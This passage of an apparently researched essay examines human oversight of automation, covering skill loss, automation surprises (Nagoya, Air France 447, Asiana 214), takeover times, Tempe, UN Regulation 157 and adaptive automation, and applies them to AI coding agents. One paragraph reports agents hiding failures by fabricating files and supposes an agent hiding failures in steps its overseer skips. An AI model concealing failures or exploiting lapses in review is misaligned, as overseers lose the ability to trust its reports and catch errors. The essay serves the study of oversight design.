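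They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators how important various plant readings were. An operator may know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures. With only eight crews in each condition, it might also have missed a real difference. In their own ratings, operators did report feeling further out of the loop when the system was more automated, which supported the model.

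The objection about the valve is persuasive, but accepting it narrows the lumberjack effect considerably. Bainbridge's operators had to handle faults in both the plant and the computer, and the two are not always separate in an accident. At Nagoya, the autopilot worked as designed in go-around mode, and the failure lay in how its commands combined with the first officer's. Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment is therefore useful evidence about one common situation, in which the process fails while the automation keeps working.

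Jamieson and Skraaning had a more general reason to distrust the laboratory results. They had argued earlier that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable, so experiments on simpler tasks cannot show how people will perform in them. If so, more experiments with students would not settle the matter. Wickens and colleagues also consider the question open for real workplaces and want more studies with professionals. For now, the trade-off has decent support in laboratory tasks, but its correlations are not a sound basis for predicting how a team of engineers will cope when a coding agent fails.

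### Skill loss among people who use AI

Failure experiments last a few hours at most, but Bainbridge also worried about what happens to skills over years. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to point out possible growths during colonoscopies. They analysed only examinations that doctors did without AI, 1,443 in total, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

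That is a large drop for such a short time, and it fits Bainbridge's prediction that an expert's skill fades when a machine does part of the job. But the two periods involved different patients, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who carried on without AI, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could account for some of the drop. The study also does not show whether the doctors lost skill or got into the habit of looking less carefully.

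*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends the worry to people who supervise AI agents. Its diagnosis is that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than a supervisor can review them, so she falls back on quick judgements. She also does less of the work herself and gradually loses the knowledge she would need to judge it, which makes her rely on the agent more.

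Their position paper connects other people's findings and reports no experiment of its own. In one of the studies it draws on, by Dhanorkar and colleagues, experienced developers overseeing coding agents treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts leave errors undetected, but they don't show that the developers had become worse at reviewing, because a busy expert might take the same shortcuts on her first day with an agent.

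Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Those people weren't supervising an agent, and brain connectivity is not a direct measure of the ability to catch a bad command.

The colonoscopy and essay studies concern people who hand part of a task to AI, so they do not directly show that oversight itself erodes skills. A developer who reviews an agent's code in the afternoon but writes her own in the morning may keep her skills, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular unassisted work for this reason. Beginners are probably worse off, because they may never acquire the skills. Bainbridge feared the same for the operators who would follow those trained in manual control.

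Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that weak oversight could change how the machine behaves. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how users respond. If a tired overseer approves whatever reads smoothly, training on those approvals could reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next overseer's job harder. This loop is plausible, but they present it only as a possibility. Researchers have already caught agents hiding failures, for example by fabricating files. An agent that could predict which steps its overseer would skip might hide its failures in those steps.

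Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as its plan unfolds. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. Both points are reasons to think oversight is difficult, but neither is evidence that people get worse at it over time. Researchers could test this by following the same reviewers for several months, planting errors in the agents' work at intervals, and comparing the reviewers with colleagues who still do the work by hand.

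## Why does automation surprise the people in charge of it?

A supervisor who stays alert and keeps her skills can still be wrong about what the machine is set to do. An automation surprise happens when an automated system does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something she did. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, list the questions pilots ask at such moments, including "How did I get into this mode?"

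Many surprises begin with a mode error, in which a person takes an action that would be right in one mode while the system is in another. The first officer at Nagoya made one when he pushed hard on the control column. In most other modes, that would have disconnected the autopilot.

### How the crew and the autopilot come apart

Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings worked out in the 1990s why automation surprises its operators, mainly by studying the flight management system, the computer that steers a modern airliner along a programmed route. The system has many modes. Pilots make some of the changes between them, and the system makes others itself, when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or needs to be kept within safe limits. On the Boeing 737-300, for example, a pilot could set a fixed rate of climb. If the aircraft couldn't keep its speed at that rate, the system switched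 modes without any input from the pilot, and the rate of climb changed sharply.

According to Woods and Sarter, surprises are most likely when the system acts without having just been instructed to, the crew don't fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing. Crews usually discover their misunderstanding from the aircraft's odd behaviour rather than its displays, for example when it flies through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then they may have little time to recover.

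One crew described a typical case in a survey by Sarter and Woods (*Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, 1993). Air traffic control had told them to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and they did not update the cruise altitude in the computer. The aircraft stayed level past the point where it should have begun to descend, and its speed fell from 280 knots to 190. Once the crew started the descent themselves, the aircraft went down at 6,000 feet a minute to regain its programmed path, set off an alert at air traffic control and accelerated to its maximum speed. No component had failed, and the information the crew needed was on a page of the cockpit computer that they had no particular reason to open.

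### What pilots knew about their modes

That survey went to 887 pilots of the 737-300 at one airline, and 135 replied. About two thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand (54% of pilots new to computerised cockpits and 11% of those who had flown one before). Pilots with incidents to report may have been more likely to reply, so the percentages are less useful than the descriptions of what happened. Twenty-eight reports were about mode changes the pilots had not commanded. Another 54 were about data entry, often because the fleet ran three slightly different versions of the software and a format that worked in one aircraft failed in another.

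Sarter and Woods then put 20 airline pilots through an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience on the aircraft, and six were finishing their training. Few had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route. But when the experimenters asked how they would abandon a takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle automatically setting engine power, 16 of the 20 left out the step of disconnecting it. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle would have pushed the levers forward again after the pilot pulled them back. Seven pilots did not know how to leave the automatic approach mode once it had locked on to the runway's guidance signals, though a pilot might have to leave it immediately to avoid another aircraft.

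The experimenters also cut off the glideslope, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The glideslope symbol and the steering bars then disappeared from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at it.

Many of these probes were questions, and a pilot who gives an incomplete answer in a quiet moment might still act correctly when she feels the levers move. Two participants said they would have held the levers back. Sarter and Woods doubted this, because a pilot who does not know that the levers will move has no reason to hold them. Either way, the study shows how someone can operate a system competently in routine conditions without understanding it well enough to handle unusual situations.

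### How often surprises happen

Automation surprises seem to be routine for pilots, according to a later survey. Robert de Boer and Karel Hurts questioned 200 Dutch airline pilots and reported in 2017 that each experienced about three surprises a year. Fewer than 10% of the cases they reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state. The figures depend on what pilots remembered and chose to call a surprise, but surprises this common are hard to blame on bad pilots.

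De Boer and Sidney Dekker used the survey to compare two explanations of automation surprise, which *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (Dekker, 2019) also contrasts. The first is that an individual pilot failed to notice or know something they should have. The second is that people and machines make sense of a situation together, and a surprise occurs when the crew's interpretation no longer fits what they see. De Boer and Dekker found that the survey data fitted the second explanation well. An airline that accepts the first will tell its pilots to monitor harder, while one that accepts the second has more reason to change what the cockpit shows them.

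### Air France 447: a handover that everybody noticed

On June 1, 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest and left two co-pilots in the cockpit. The following account relies on the final report of the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau.

At 02:10:05, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. One co-pilot said that he had the controls. The flight controls also changed from "normal law" to "alternate law". In normal law, the computers prevent a pilot who pulls back on the stick from raising the nose so far that the wings stall and lose much of their lift. Alternate law removes that protection, so the same pull can stall the aircraft.

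The pilot flying pulled the nose up. Within about 20 seconds, his colleague said that they had lost the speeds, and read out the change to alternate law. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and slowed. The stall warning had already sounded briefly. At 02:10:51 it started again and continued for 54 seconds, while the pilot applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up.

The captain came back at about 02:11:40. Around then, the measured airspeed fell so low that the computers rejected the data used for the stall warning. The warning stopped, although the aircraft was deeply stalled and falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. A little later the pilot pushed the nose down, which was the right response, but this made the data valid again and the warning returned. The aircraft hit the sea at 02:14:28, killing everyone on board.

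The investigators could not establish what the pilot believed when he first pulled up. He may have assumed that the computers would still prevent a stall, which would make the pull a mode error. He may also have thought the aircraft was flying too fast, and the steering bars on his display, which vanished and reappeared several times, may have encouraged him to pull up. The crew never said that the aircraft had stalled.

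The transfer of control was obvious, since an alarm sounded when the autopilot disconnected and the pilot answered it aloud. But the crew had no explanation that connected the alarms and showed them what to do next. Valid airspeed readings returned within about a minute, but by then the aircraft was in a far worse state than when the autopilot disconnected. Woods and Sarter had described this problem a decade earlier as the escalation principle. As a situation gets worse, a crew must look up, interpret and share more information, so a confusing interface hinders them most when the trouble is worst.

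### Asiana 214: a handover that nobody noticed

On July 6, 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 with 307 people on board crashed while landing at San Francisco in clear weather. The pilot flying was an experienced captain new to the 777, with an instructor beside him. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash.

The aircraft was too high, so at about 1,600 feet the pilot selected a mode called flight level change to descend faster. But the autopilot's target altitude was set to 3,000 feet in case the landing was abandoned, so the aircraft began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. Together, these actions put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, which leaves the levers where they are and does not control speed. HOLD appeared on the display, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed it.

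The target speed was 137 knots. The NTSB's early reading of the flight recorder gave this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Height (feet) | Airspeed (knots) |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | 1,000 | 149 |
| 34 | 500 | 134 |
| 16 | 200 | 118 |
| 8 | 125 | 112 |
| 3 | Almost at the ground | 103 |

At first the falling speed looked right, because the aircraft had been too fast. The pilots expected the autothrottle to add power at 137 knots, but 34 seconds before impact the speed was already below that and still falling. At around 200 feet they realised they were low and slow, and they pushed the thrust levers forward about eight seconds before impact. The aircraft hit the seawall short of the runway, and three passengers died.

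For over a minute nobody was controlling the aircraft's speed, although the autothrottle was working as designed and the pilot, who was steering by hand, had good reason to feel in control. The NTSB blamed the crew's handling of the approach and their poor monitoring of airspeed. It also listed two contributing factors: the autothrottle was complex, and the manuals and training described it inadequately.

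### The robot that went home

Accident reports rarely show where people were looking. Frédéric Dehais and his colleagues at ISAE, a French aerospace institute, staged a conflict between people and automation in which they could measure this. *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions* (Dehais, Causse and colleagues, 2012) describes the first experiment, with 13 defence staff who had experience of operating robots. Each sat in a closed room and supervised a real robot outdoors through a screen showing live video, a map and several status panels. The robot drove itself to a search area. Near the target, the operator took over with a joystick to read the messages on the target's two sides. When the operator released the joystick, the robot resumed driving itself.

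While the operator was steering, the experimenter simulated a low battery, which made the robot head for base whenever she let go. On the screen, the battery icon turned orange above the words "Low battery", the mode indicator switched from manual to supervised and flashed twice, and the mission panel changed to "Back to base". The experimenters had trained every participant on this failure and told them to let the robot go home immediately.

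Nine of the 13 kept steering the robot back to the target. They said afterwards that its behaviour had surprised them and that they had noticed none of the changes on the screen. They had spent 95% of their viewing time on the video, and their heart rates were about 17 beats a minute above rest, compared with 3 for the four who understood. Psychologists call this attentional tunnelling, in which a person concentrates so hard on one display or task that she neglects information that would correct her. Tessier and Dehais classify the struggle over the steering as competition, because either side could pre-empt the other.

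The four who understood had looked around the screen more from the start of the mission, and their heart rates had been lower before the battery failed. Perhaps some people are less prone to tunnelling, but four people are too few to show that.

Tunnelling may not be the whole explanation. *Authority sharing in human-robot systems* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2010) reports an earlier count of the experiment, in which ten of 14 participants persisted, and lists the alarms each person looked at. Seven of the ten had looked at at least one alarm, and two had looked at both "supervised" and "Back to base" without working out what was happening. All four who understood had looked at the battery icon and at least one other alarm. The mode indicator showed that control had changed hands, but only the battery icon showed why, and people may have needed both.

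### Interrupting the operator's gaze

For the second experiment in *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011) removed the video that operators were staring at. An extra alarm in the corner of the screen would probably not have helped people who were already missing three. When the battery failed, the video disappeared for one second, and a message explaining the robot's behaviour replaced it for three. The video then returned with the message laid over it for three more seconds. The robot stood still throughout.

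In a control group without the interruption, 8 of 12 people persisted. All 11 who got the message understood the failure, and 10 let the robot go home. Tessier and Dehais report that nine gave control back at once. The tenth was probably the participant who, in the earlier write-up by Mercier and colleagues, held on for 26 seconds first. With the video gone, 82% looked at another part of the screen within a second, most often at the battery gauge.

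This is a large effect for a simple intervention, but the experiment cannot show which feature of the message produced it. The message blanked the video, appeared where people were already looking, gave the reason in words and came while the robot was stationary. A plain message over the video might have worked nearly as well. The one person who kept going throughout had understood the message but thought the battery would last, a disagreement about risk that no alert could have fixed.

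Even so, the experiments and accidents suggest that when control changes without the person ordering it, the system should announce the change where she is already looking and give the reason. A disappearing symbol is a poor warning, as the lost glideslope showed, and so is a warning that stops while the danger continues. But taking over her display is dangerous if she needs it to avoid a collision. Dehais and colleagues would reserve this technique for serious hazards, after ordinary alerts have failed. Using it for every mode change would also teach people to wait for the display to come back.

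### Modes in AI agents

The clearest modes of a coding agent are its permission settings. A developer may be able to choose between approving every change, approving only commands, and letting the agent act without approval. If she types "clean up the test data", the agent asks first in one setting and deletes files without asking in another. She makes a mode error if she gives the instruction casually because she expects the agent to ask, but it is in the setting that doesn't.

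Remembered approvals are harder to keep track of. Suppose a user is working on a scratch copy of a database and tells the agent not to ask again before running the command that resets it. A week later the project's configuration points to the customers' database, and the same command runs without a prompt. The only sign is the missing prompt, but she would also see no prompt if the agent were doing nothing risky. The agent would have asked again if the approval had covered only the scratch database or had expired at the end of the day.

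Instructions also work somewhat like modes, since they change how the agent responds to the same request. They can change even when the developer does nothing. A colleague might edit a shared instruction file, or the program might compress a long session, as may have happened with Yue's inbox. The company that supplies the model may also replace it overnight. The 737 pilots with three versions of one program had a mild form of this problem.

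A status line could show the current permissions and flag any change the developer did not make. It would help less when an agent ignores an instruction. An engineer can write down exactly when the 777's autothrottle enters HOLD, and a pilot can learn the rule. A language model, however, may follow an instruction a hundred times and then ignore it, even though no setting has changed and the instruction is still in its input. A developer who knew every setting would still be surprised, because this is not a mode error.

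Pilots also tend to discover a misunderstanding because the aircraft visibly misbehaves. If a coding agent deletes a file by mistake, there may be no sign of it until somebody needs the file. But developers can take more time than pilots, because a program can hold an agent's next tool call until they understand the last one. The crew of Air France 447 had four minutes and 23 seconds to work out what was wrong, and could not pause the flight while they did so.

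## How long does a person need to take control back?

Four minutes were not enough for the crew of Air France 447, while a driver may need only two seconds to grab the wheel and brake. A takeover, in which control passes from a machine to a person, has six steps. The person notices that something has happened, looks in the right place, understands the situation, decides what to do, acts, and stabilises the machine. The takeover is safe only if

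t(notice) + t(look) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(act) + t(stabilise) < T

where T is the time from the first warning to irreversible harm. The steps can overlap, because drivers often reach for the wheel while still working out what is wrong, so the sum is slightly pessimistic. A designer can make a takeover safer by shortening a step or by lengthening T.

### How quickly drivers respond

Most measurements of takeovers come from driving simulators. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. Typically, the car drove itself while the participant did something else, until an alarm signalled that she should take over. Her takeover time ran from the alarm until she first braked, steered or pressed a button, so it excluded the time she needed to stabilise the car.

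The studies reported 520 average times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and had an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Many studies also compared two conditions directly:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device, rather than not | +1.33 |
| Eyes closed, rather than alert with no other task | +1.19 |
| Hands-free visual task, rather than no task | +0.29 |
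| Request to take over, rather than none | −0.58 |
| Second takeover, rather than the first | −1.00 |
| Request by sound or vibration, rather than only on a display | −1.41 |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. The practice effect is a reason to distrust the faster results, because a real driver may go weeks without a takeover and will then respond more like a participant on a first attempt. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, although more realistic simulators did not produce significantly different averages.

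Drivers also responded faster when they had less time. They took an average of 2.25 seconds in the most urgent situations and 3.95 in the least urgent, and the longest average came from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown. Takeover time therefore depends partly on how fast people can respond and partly on how fast they think they need to. A fast response isn't necessarily a good one. According to one of the earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues summarise, longer warnings are associated with better driving after the takeover, and less than seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver.

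### Slow drivers and unsteady ones

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied non-urgent takeovers, such as those before a planned motorway exit. In a simulator at 70 mph, 26 drivers resumed control on request while either monitoring the car or reading a newspaper. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. A car at that speed travels about 60 metres in 1.9 seconds and about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. Drivers who were reading took longer, and their times varied more.

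Some of the slow drivers may have seen no reason to hurry. Even so, Eriksson and Stanton criticised the habit of designing handovers around the average driver, and a simple calculation supports their criticism. Suppose takeover times average 3 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. Half the drivers would respond within 2.7 seconds, but about one in 50 would need more than 7 seconds, and one in 1,000 more than 11.

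Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the average takeover time and its standard deviation, so when drivers take longer on average, their times also tend to vary more. In a later talk, *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020), Martens and Zhang cautioned that individuals could be much slower than these averages and that collisions are outliers in the distribution.

A driver who responds promptly may still need time to drive well. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) switched off a simulated car's automation either at regular intervals or when drivers had looked away from the road for long enough. Eye tracking and the car's movements suggested that drivers took about 15 seconds to resume control. That is more than five times the average in Zhang's collection, probably in large part because the studies there measured only the time until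 drivers first touched the controls.

### Tempe: an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 mph. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she was looking down towards her phone. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

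| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The software switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle", and predicts that she will stay out of the car's path |
| 1.5 | The software finds her partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency, but holds back from braking for one second |
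| About 1 | The operator looks back at the road |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |
| 0.7 after impact | The operator brakes |

Whenever the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. That second used up most of the time left, and the car did not alert the operator during it. Uber also disabled Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its own system was driving.

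Nobody can take over a car in 0.2 seconds. Even the fastest average takeover time in Zhang's collection was more than three times as long. But the car could have stopped from 44 mph in about 22 metres at the braking rate police calculated for that road. The operator would have stopped short of the pedestrian if she had started braking hard within about four seconds of the radar's first detection. The NTSB also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

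An earlier alarm would have required better software. At 5.6 seconds the software classified the object as outside the car's path, and an alarm for every such object would have sounded constantly. A machine also needs time to detect and assess a danger before it can warn anyone, which leaves the person less time to respond.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's distraction, and prosecutors later charged her for it. The agency also criticised Uber for not supervising its operators properly or guarding against their complacency. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's emergency braking available again and let its own system brake as hard as its limits allowed, even when braking could only make a collision less severe.

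### What the car must do if nobody responds

Regulators require manufacturers to account for takeover times. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that drive themselves within a lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and separate oncoming traffic. When such a car can't continue by itself, it must issue a transition demand, a request that the driver take over. It must keep driving while it waits, suspend whatever the driver was watching on its built-in screens, and escalate the demand within four seconds.

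If the driver does not take over, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, in which it switches on the hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s². It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting the manoeuvre, unless there is a severe failure, in which case it may start at once. A car that held 130 km/h for those ten seconds would travel 361 metres, and braking would add nine seconds and 163 metres. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before reaching it. At 130 km/h, that means more than half a kilometre before the exit, unless the car slows down beforehand.

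The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment would have missed the ten-second deadline by a wide margin, but the car would then have stopped. A stopped car is still a hazard on a motorway, so the regulation requires it to stop in the safest place it can reach. If a collision is imminent, the car has to brake or swerve without waiting for the driver, just as some fighter jets pull up automatically to avoid hitting the ground.

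The car must also check in advance whether the driver is able to take over. If it cannot confirm at least two signs, such as blinking, head movement or use of the controls, within the last 30 seconds, it must warn the driver immediately. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must issue a transition demand. Uber's car had an inward-facing camera, but it only recorded the operator looking away.

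### Thirty minutes in a nuclear plant

Nuclear regulators allow people far longer. Under *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), the British Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for its inspectors, a plant should need no human action for about 30 minutes after a safety system is called on. If a fault could cause harm sooner, the safety system should start automatically. When the plant relies on an operator, its owner must show that the operator has enough time to detect the fault, diagnose it, plan a response and carry it out.

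The 30 minutes are a cautious design assumption, chosen because a reactor can fail in many ways and the fault may be hard to diagnose. Operators may act earlier, and the owner of a simpler facility can argue for a shorter period. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes as an example for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant. In the US, ANSI's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) set time requirements that a design had to meet before its safety analysis could rely on an operator's action.

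Regulators measure the operator's time from different points. ONR counts from when the operator learns of the problem, while the association of Western European regulators counts from the event that caused it. At Tempe, the first method would have given 0.2 seconds and the second at least 5.6. A limit that starts with the event is stricter for the operator, because a slow alarm uses up some of her time.

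ONR's guide also limits the operator's authority. She can start a safety system herself, but the design should prevent her from cancelling a correct action the system has begun. This stops a hurried operator with the wrong diagnosis from switching off protection she needs. The safety system therefore has what Mercier and colleagues call a control guarantee, at least while its action is correct.

### Cars that may ask the driver to take over

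Carmakers have recently been withdrawing SAE level 3 cars of this kind. Mercedes introduced the first such system in the US in late 2023 and withdrew it, at least temporarily, in January 2026, according to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. BMW then dropped its own system from the updated 7 Series. Until then, they had been the only companies offering level 3 in Germany, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*.

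The reported reasons were commercial. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) describes the technology as expensive and usable in only a few situations. BMW's system, for example, worked only on motorways at up to 60 km/h. S&P Global (2026) adds that Stellantis shelved its programme in 2025, and says customers were disappointed by regular deactivation, among other things. Drivers who pay thousands of euros so they can look away from the road presumably dislike having to take over again every few minutes.

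BMW and Mercedes are concentrating on advanced level 2 systems instead. Level 2 does not guarantee the driver ten seconds' warning, because she is supposed to be watching the whole time. This makes the car easier to sell, but the driver, like the Tempe operator, again has to notice the danger herself.

Other companies are still pursuing level 3 or something close to it. GM plans to introduce an eyes-off system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). Volkswagen has begun road tests in Hefei, China, and wants the technology ready by 2027, but its permit does not allow sales (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, which are expected to take effect in January 2027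 (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*).

### When the harm takes half a second

Suppose a car with no fallback needs its driver to take over within ten seconds because the lane markings are about to end. In a second case, a developer is answering email when her coding agent starts a command that deletes a table of customer records in half a second. The times below are invented, but the driver's times roughly match those in the experiments.

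| Step | Driver (seconds) | Developer (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 1 | 2 |
| Look | 0.5 | 1 |
| Understand | 1.5 | 6 |
| Decide | 0.5 | 1 |
| Act | 0.5 | 1 |
| Stabilise | 11 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 11 |
| Time available (T) | 10 | 0.5 |

The driver touches the wheel after four seconds, with six to spare, but she isn't driving steadily until five seconds after the markings end. That delay could cause a crash on a bend, though it may not matter on a straight, empty road. The fallback in Regulation 157 would not necessarily help her, because the system switches off when she takes over. The fallback protects people better when a driver doesn't respond than when a driver responds badly.

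The developer cannot stop the command in time. A perfect alert would save the two seconds she needs to notice the command, but she would still need nine more. Even if she were already looking at the right window, she would need eight seconds to read the command, decide and press a button, and the records would have been gone for most of that time. A faster alert can still help when the harm builds up gradually, as when an agent deletes thousands of files over a minute or two.

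If the program waits P seconds before running the command, the developer has P + 0.5 seconds to intervene instead of 0.5. A five-second pause would still be too short for her, and the command would run without her approval, as at level 6 of the 1978 scale. A permission prompt that waits indefinitely gives her as long as she needs, though she may still not read the command carefully.

T also grows if the damage is reversible. If the database keeps deleted records for a day, the developer has a day to notice the deletion and undo it. But an email to a customer can't be recalled, so for such actions only a pause before execution helps.

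A car at 130 km/h needs nine seconds of braking to stop, but most software agents can pause at once. They should pause between commands, because interrupting a command can leave a database half changed. Waiting for approval can also do harm when an agent is defending a server, because it gives the intruder more time. This resembles a fast fault in a reactor, for which ONR expects designers to provide an automatic response instead of relying on an operator.

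## Who should decide when control changes hands?

A car that follows UN Regulation 157 normally gives its driver at least ten seconds to take over, but the car determines when those seconds start. In other systems, the person decides when control changes hands, or either the person or the system can start the change.

If only the person can change the division of control, each change adds to her work. She needs help most when she is busiest, which is also when she has the least attention to spare for deciding what to hand over. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) reports this as a common criticism of adaptable automation. The person may also be too absorbed to notice that she needs help.

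Adaptive automation spares the operator this work by letting the machine decide when control changes hands. But the machine may hand back a task she has lost track of, or take one she is halfway through, and she cannot reverse the change. *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017) describes a partial remedy from military research, in which the operator agrees before the mission to a contract that sets out whose decisions take precedence and when. The machine still chooses when to switch, but within limits she has accepted.

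With mixed initiative, the two may compete for control, as the operators and the robot with the low battery did.

### How a machine decides when to switch

A machine that starts a change of control needs a trigger, a rule that turns a measurement into a decision to switch.

| Trigger | How the machine computes it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Critical event | Checks for events on a list, such as an engine fire | Misses overload that has no listed cause, and fires even if the person is coping |
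| Measured performance | Compares her recent speed or errors with a standard | Reacts only after performance has dropped, and can mistake a change of goal for a failure |
| Model of the operator | Predicts her workload or attention from, say, the number of tasks and the time she has spent monitoring | Describes a typical person, who may be unlike her |
| Brain activity | Compares the strength of certain rhythms with a personal threshold | Blinks, speech and movement disturb the signal |
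| Heart rate | Compares her pulse with a baseline | Exertion and emotion also change it |
| Gaze | Tracks where she looks and for how long | Cannot show whether she understood what she saw |

A trigger can be accurate and still fire at a bad time. In one simulated car, the automation switched off once drivers had looked away for long enough. It measured their inattention correctly but gave them control when they were poorly prepared to take it.

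Combining several signals does not necessarily help. Hussein Abbass and colleagues tested three triggers in air traffic control: brain activity, traffic complexity, and the two combined. Hussein and Abbass report that participants rated the task as less complex and their own performance as better when the system used brain activity alone.

Designers also have to set the workload threshold at which the machine steps in. A higher threshold leaves the person with more work, but she may stay better informed. Christina Rusnock and Christopher Geiger found that a higher threshold improved situation awareness in some tasks but only added workload in others. A single threshold can also make control flip back and forth, because help lowers her workload, the machine withdraws the help, and her workload rises again. Setting a lower threshold for withdrawing help than for giving it reduces this problem.

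Giving people too little work is also a problem. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* recommends keeping people's workload within a range, so the machine should do less when there is little to do.

### Giving work back to keep people alert

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested a way of returning work to people who had been monitoring for too long. Participants monitored an automated system that managed the engines over three 30-minute sessions. As in the 1993 complacency experiment, they also did two tasks by hand.

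After 40 minutes, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes, regardless of how well they had been monitoring. In a second group, the system returned the task only to people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard. The control groups never got the task back.

All the groups detected few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. After the manual period, both adaptive groups detected significantly more. This is good evidence for Bainbridge's advice that operators should run a plant by hand for part of each shift, although the benefit could be observed for only the remaining 40 minutes of automated running.

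For the first group, control changed hands on a fixed schedule, based on a simple model in which any operator's monitoring would be poor by then. This improved monitoring without measuring anyone. A fixed schedule also lets people know when the change is coming, so a designer should probably try one before fitting operators with sensors.

### Measuring workload from brain activity

Physiological triggers have the advantage of working continuously without requiring the person to do anything extra. Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, tested an EEG-based trigger on 12 student air traffic controllers in a realistic simulator. EEG, or electroencephalography, records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. As a task gets harder, theta rhythms tend to strengthen and alpha rhythms to weaken.

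Each student first handled three minutes of easy traffic and three of hard traffic so the software could learn to recognise high workload in that person. During the test, the software filtered out blinks and analysed the signal in overlapping two-second stretches. When the resulting index passed the student's threshold, the radar screen hid aircraft irrelevant to the student's sector, suppressed all but critical alerts and made collision warnings easier to notice.

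The students worked through one 15-minute scenario with this help available and a similar one without it. The help came on mostly during the hard traffic, as intended, and reduced their workload.

The experiment compared help with no help, so it cannot show that brain activity was a good way to time the help. Counting the aircraft on the screen, or giving the students a button to request help, might have worked just as well. The system also changed only what the students saw and left them in control of the traffic throughout, so a false trigger would be far less disruptive than an unwanted takeover.

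### One supervisor and 200 searchers

*On Using Mixed-Initiative Control* (Hardin and Goodrich, 2009) compared all three arrangements. Participants had ten minutes to find five missing people in a simulated wilderness, using 200 robotic searchers. They also had to decide whether each object the searchers found came from a missing person's backpack.

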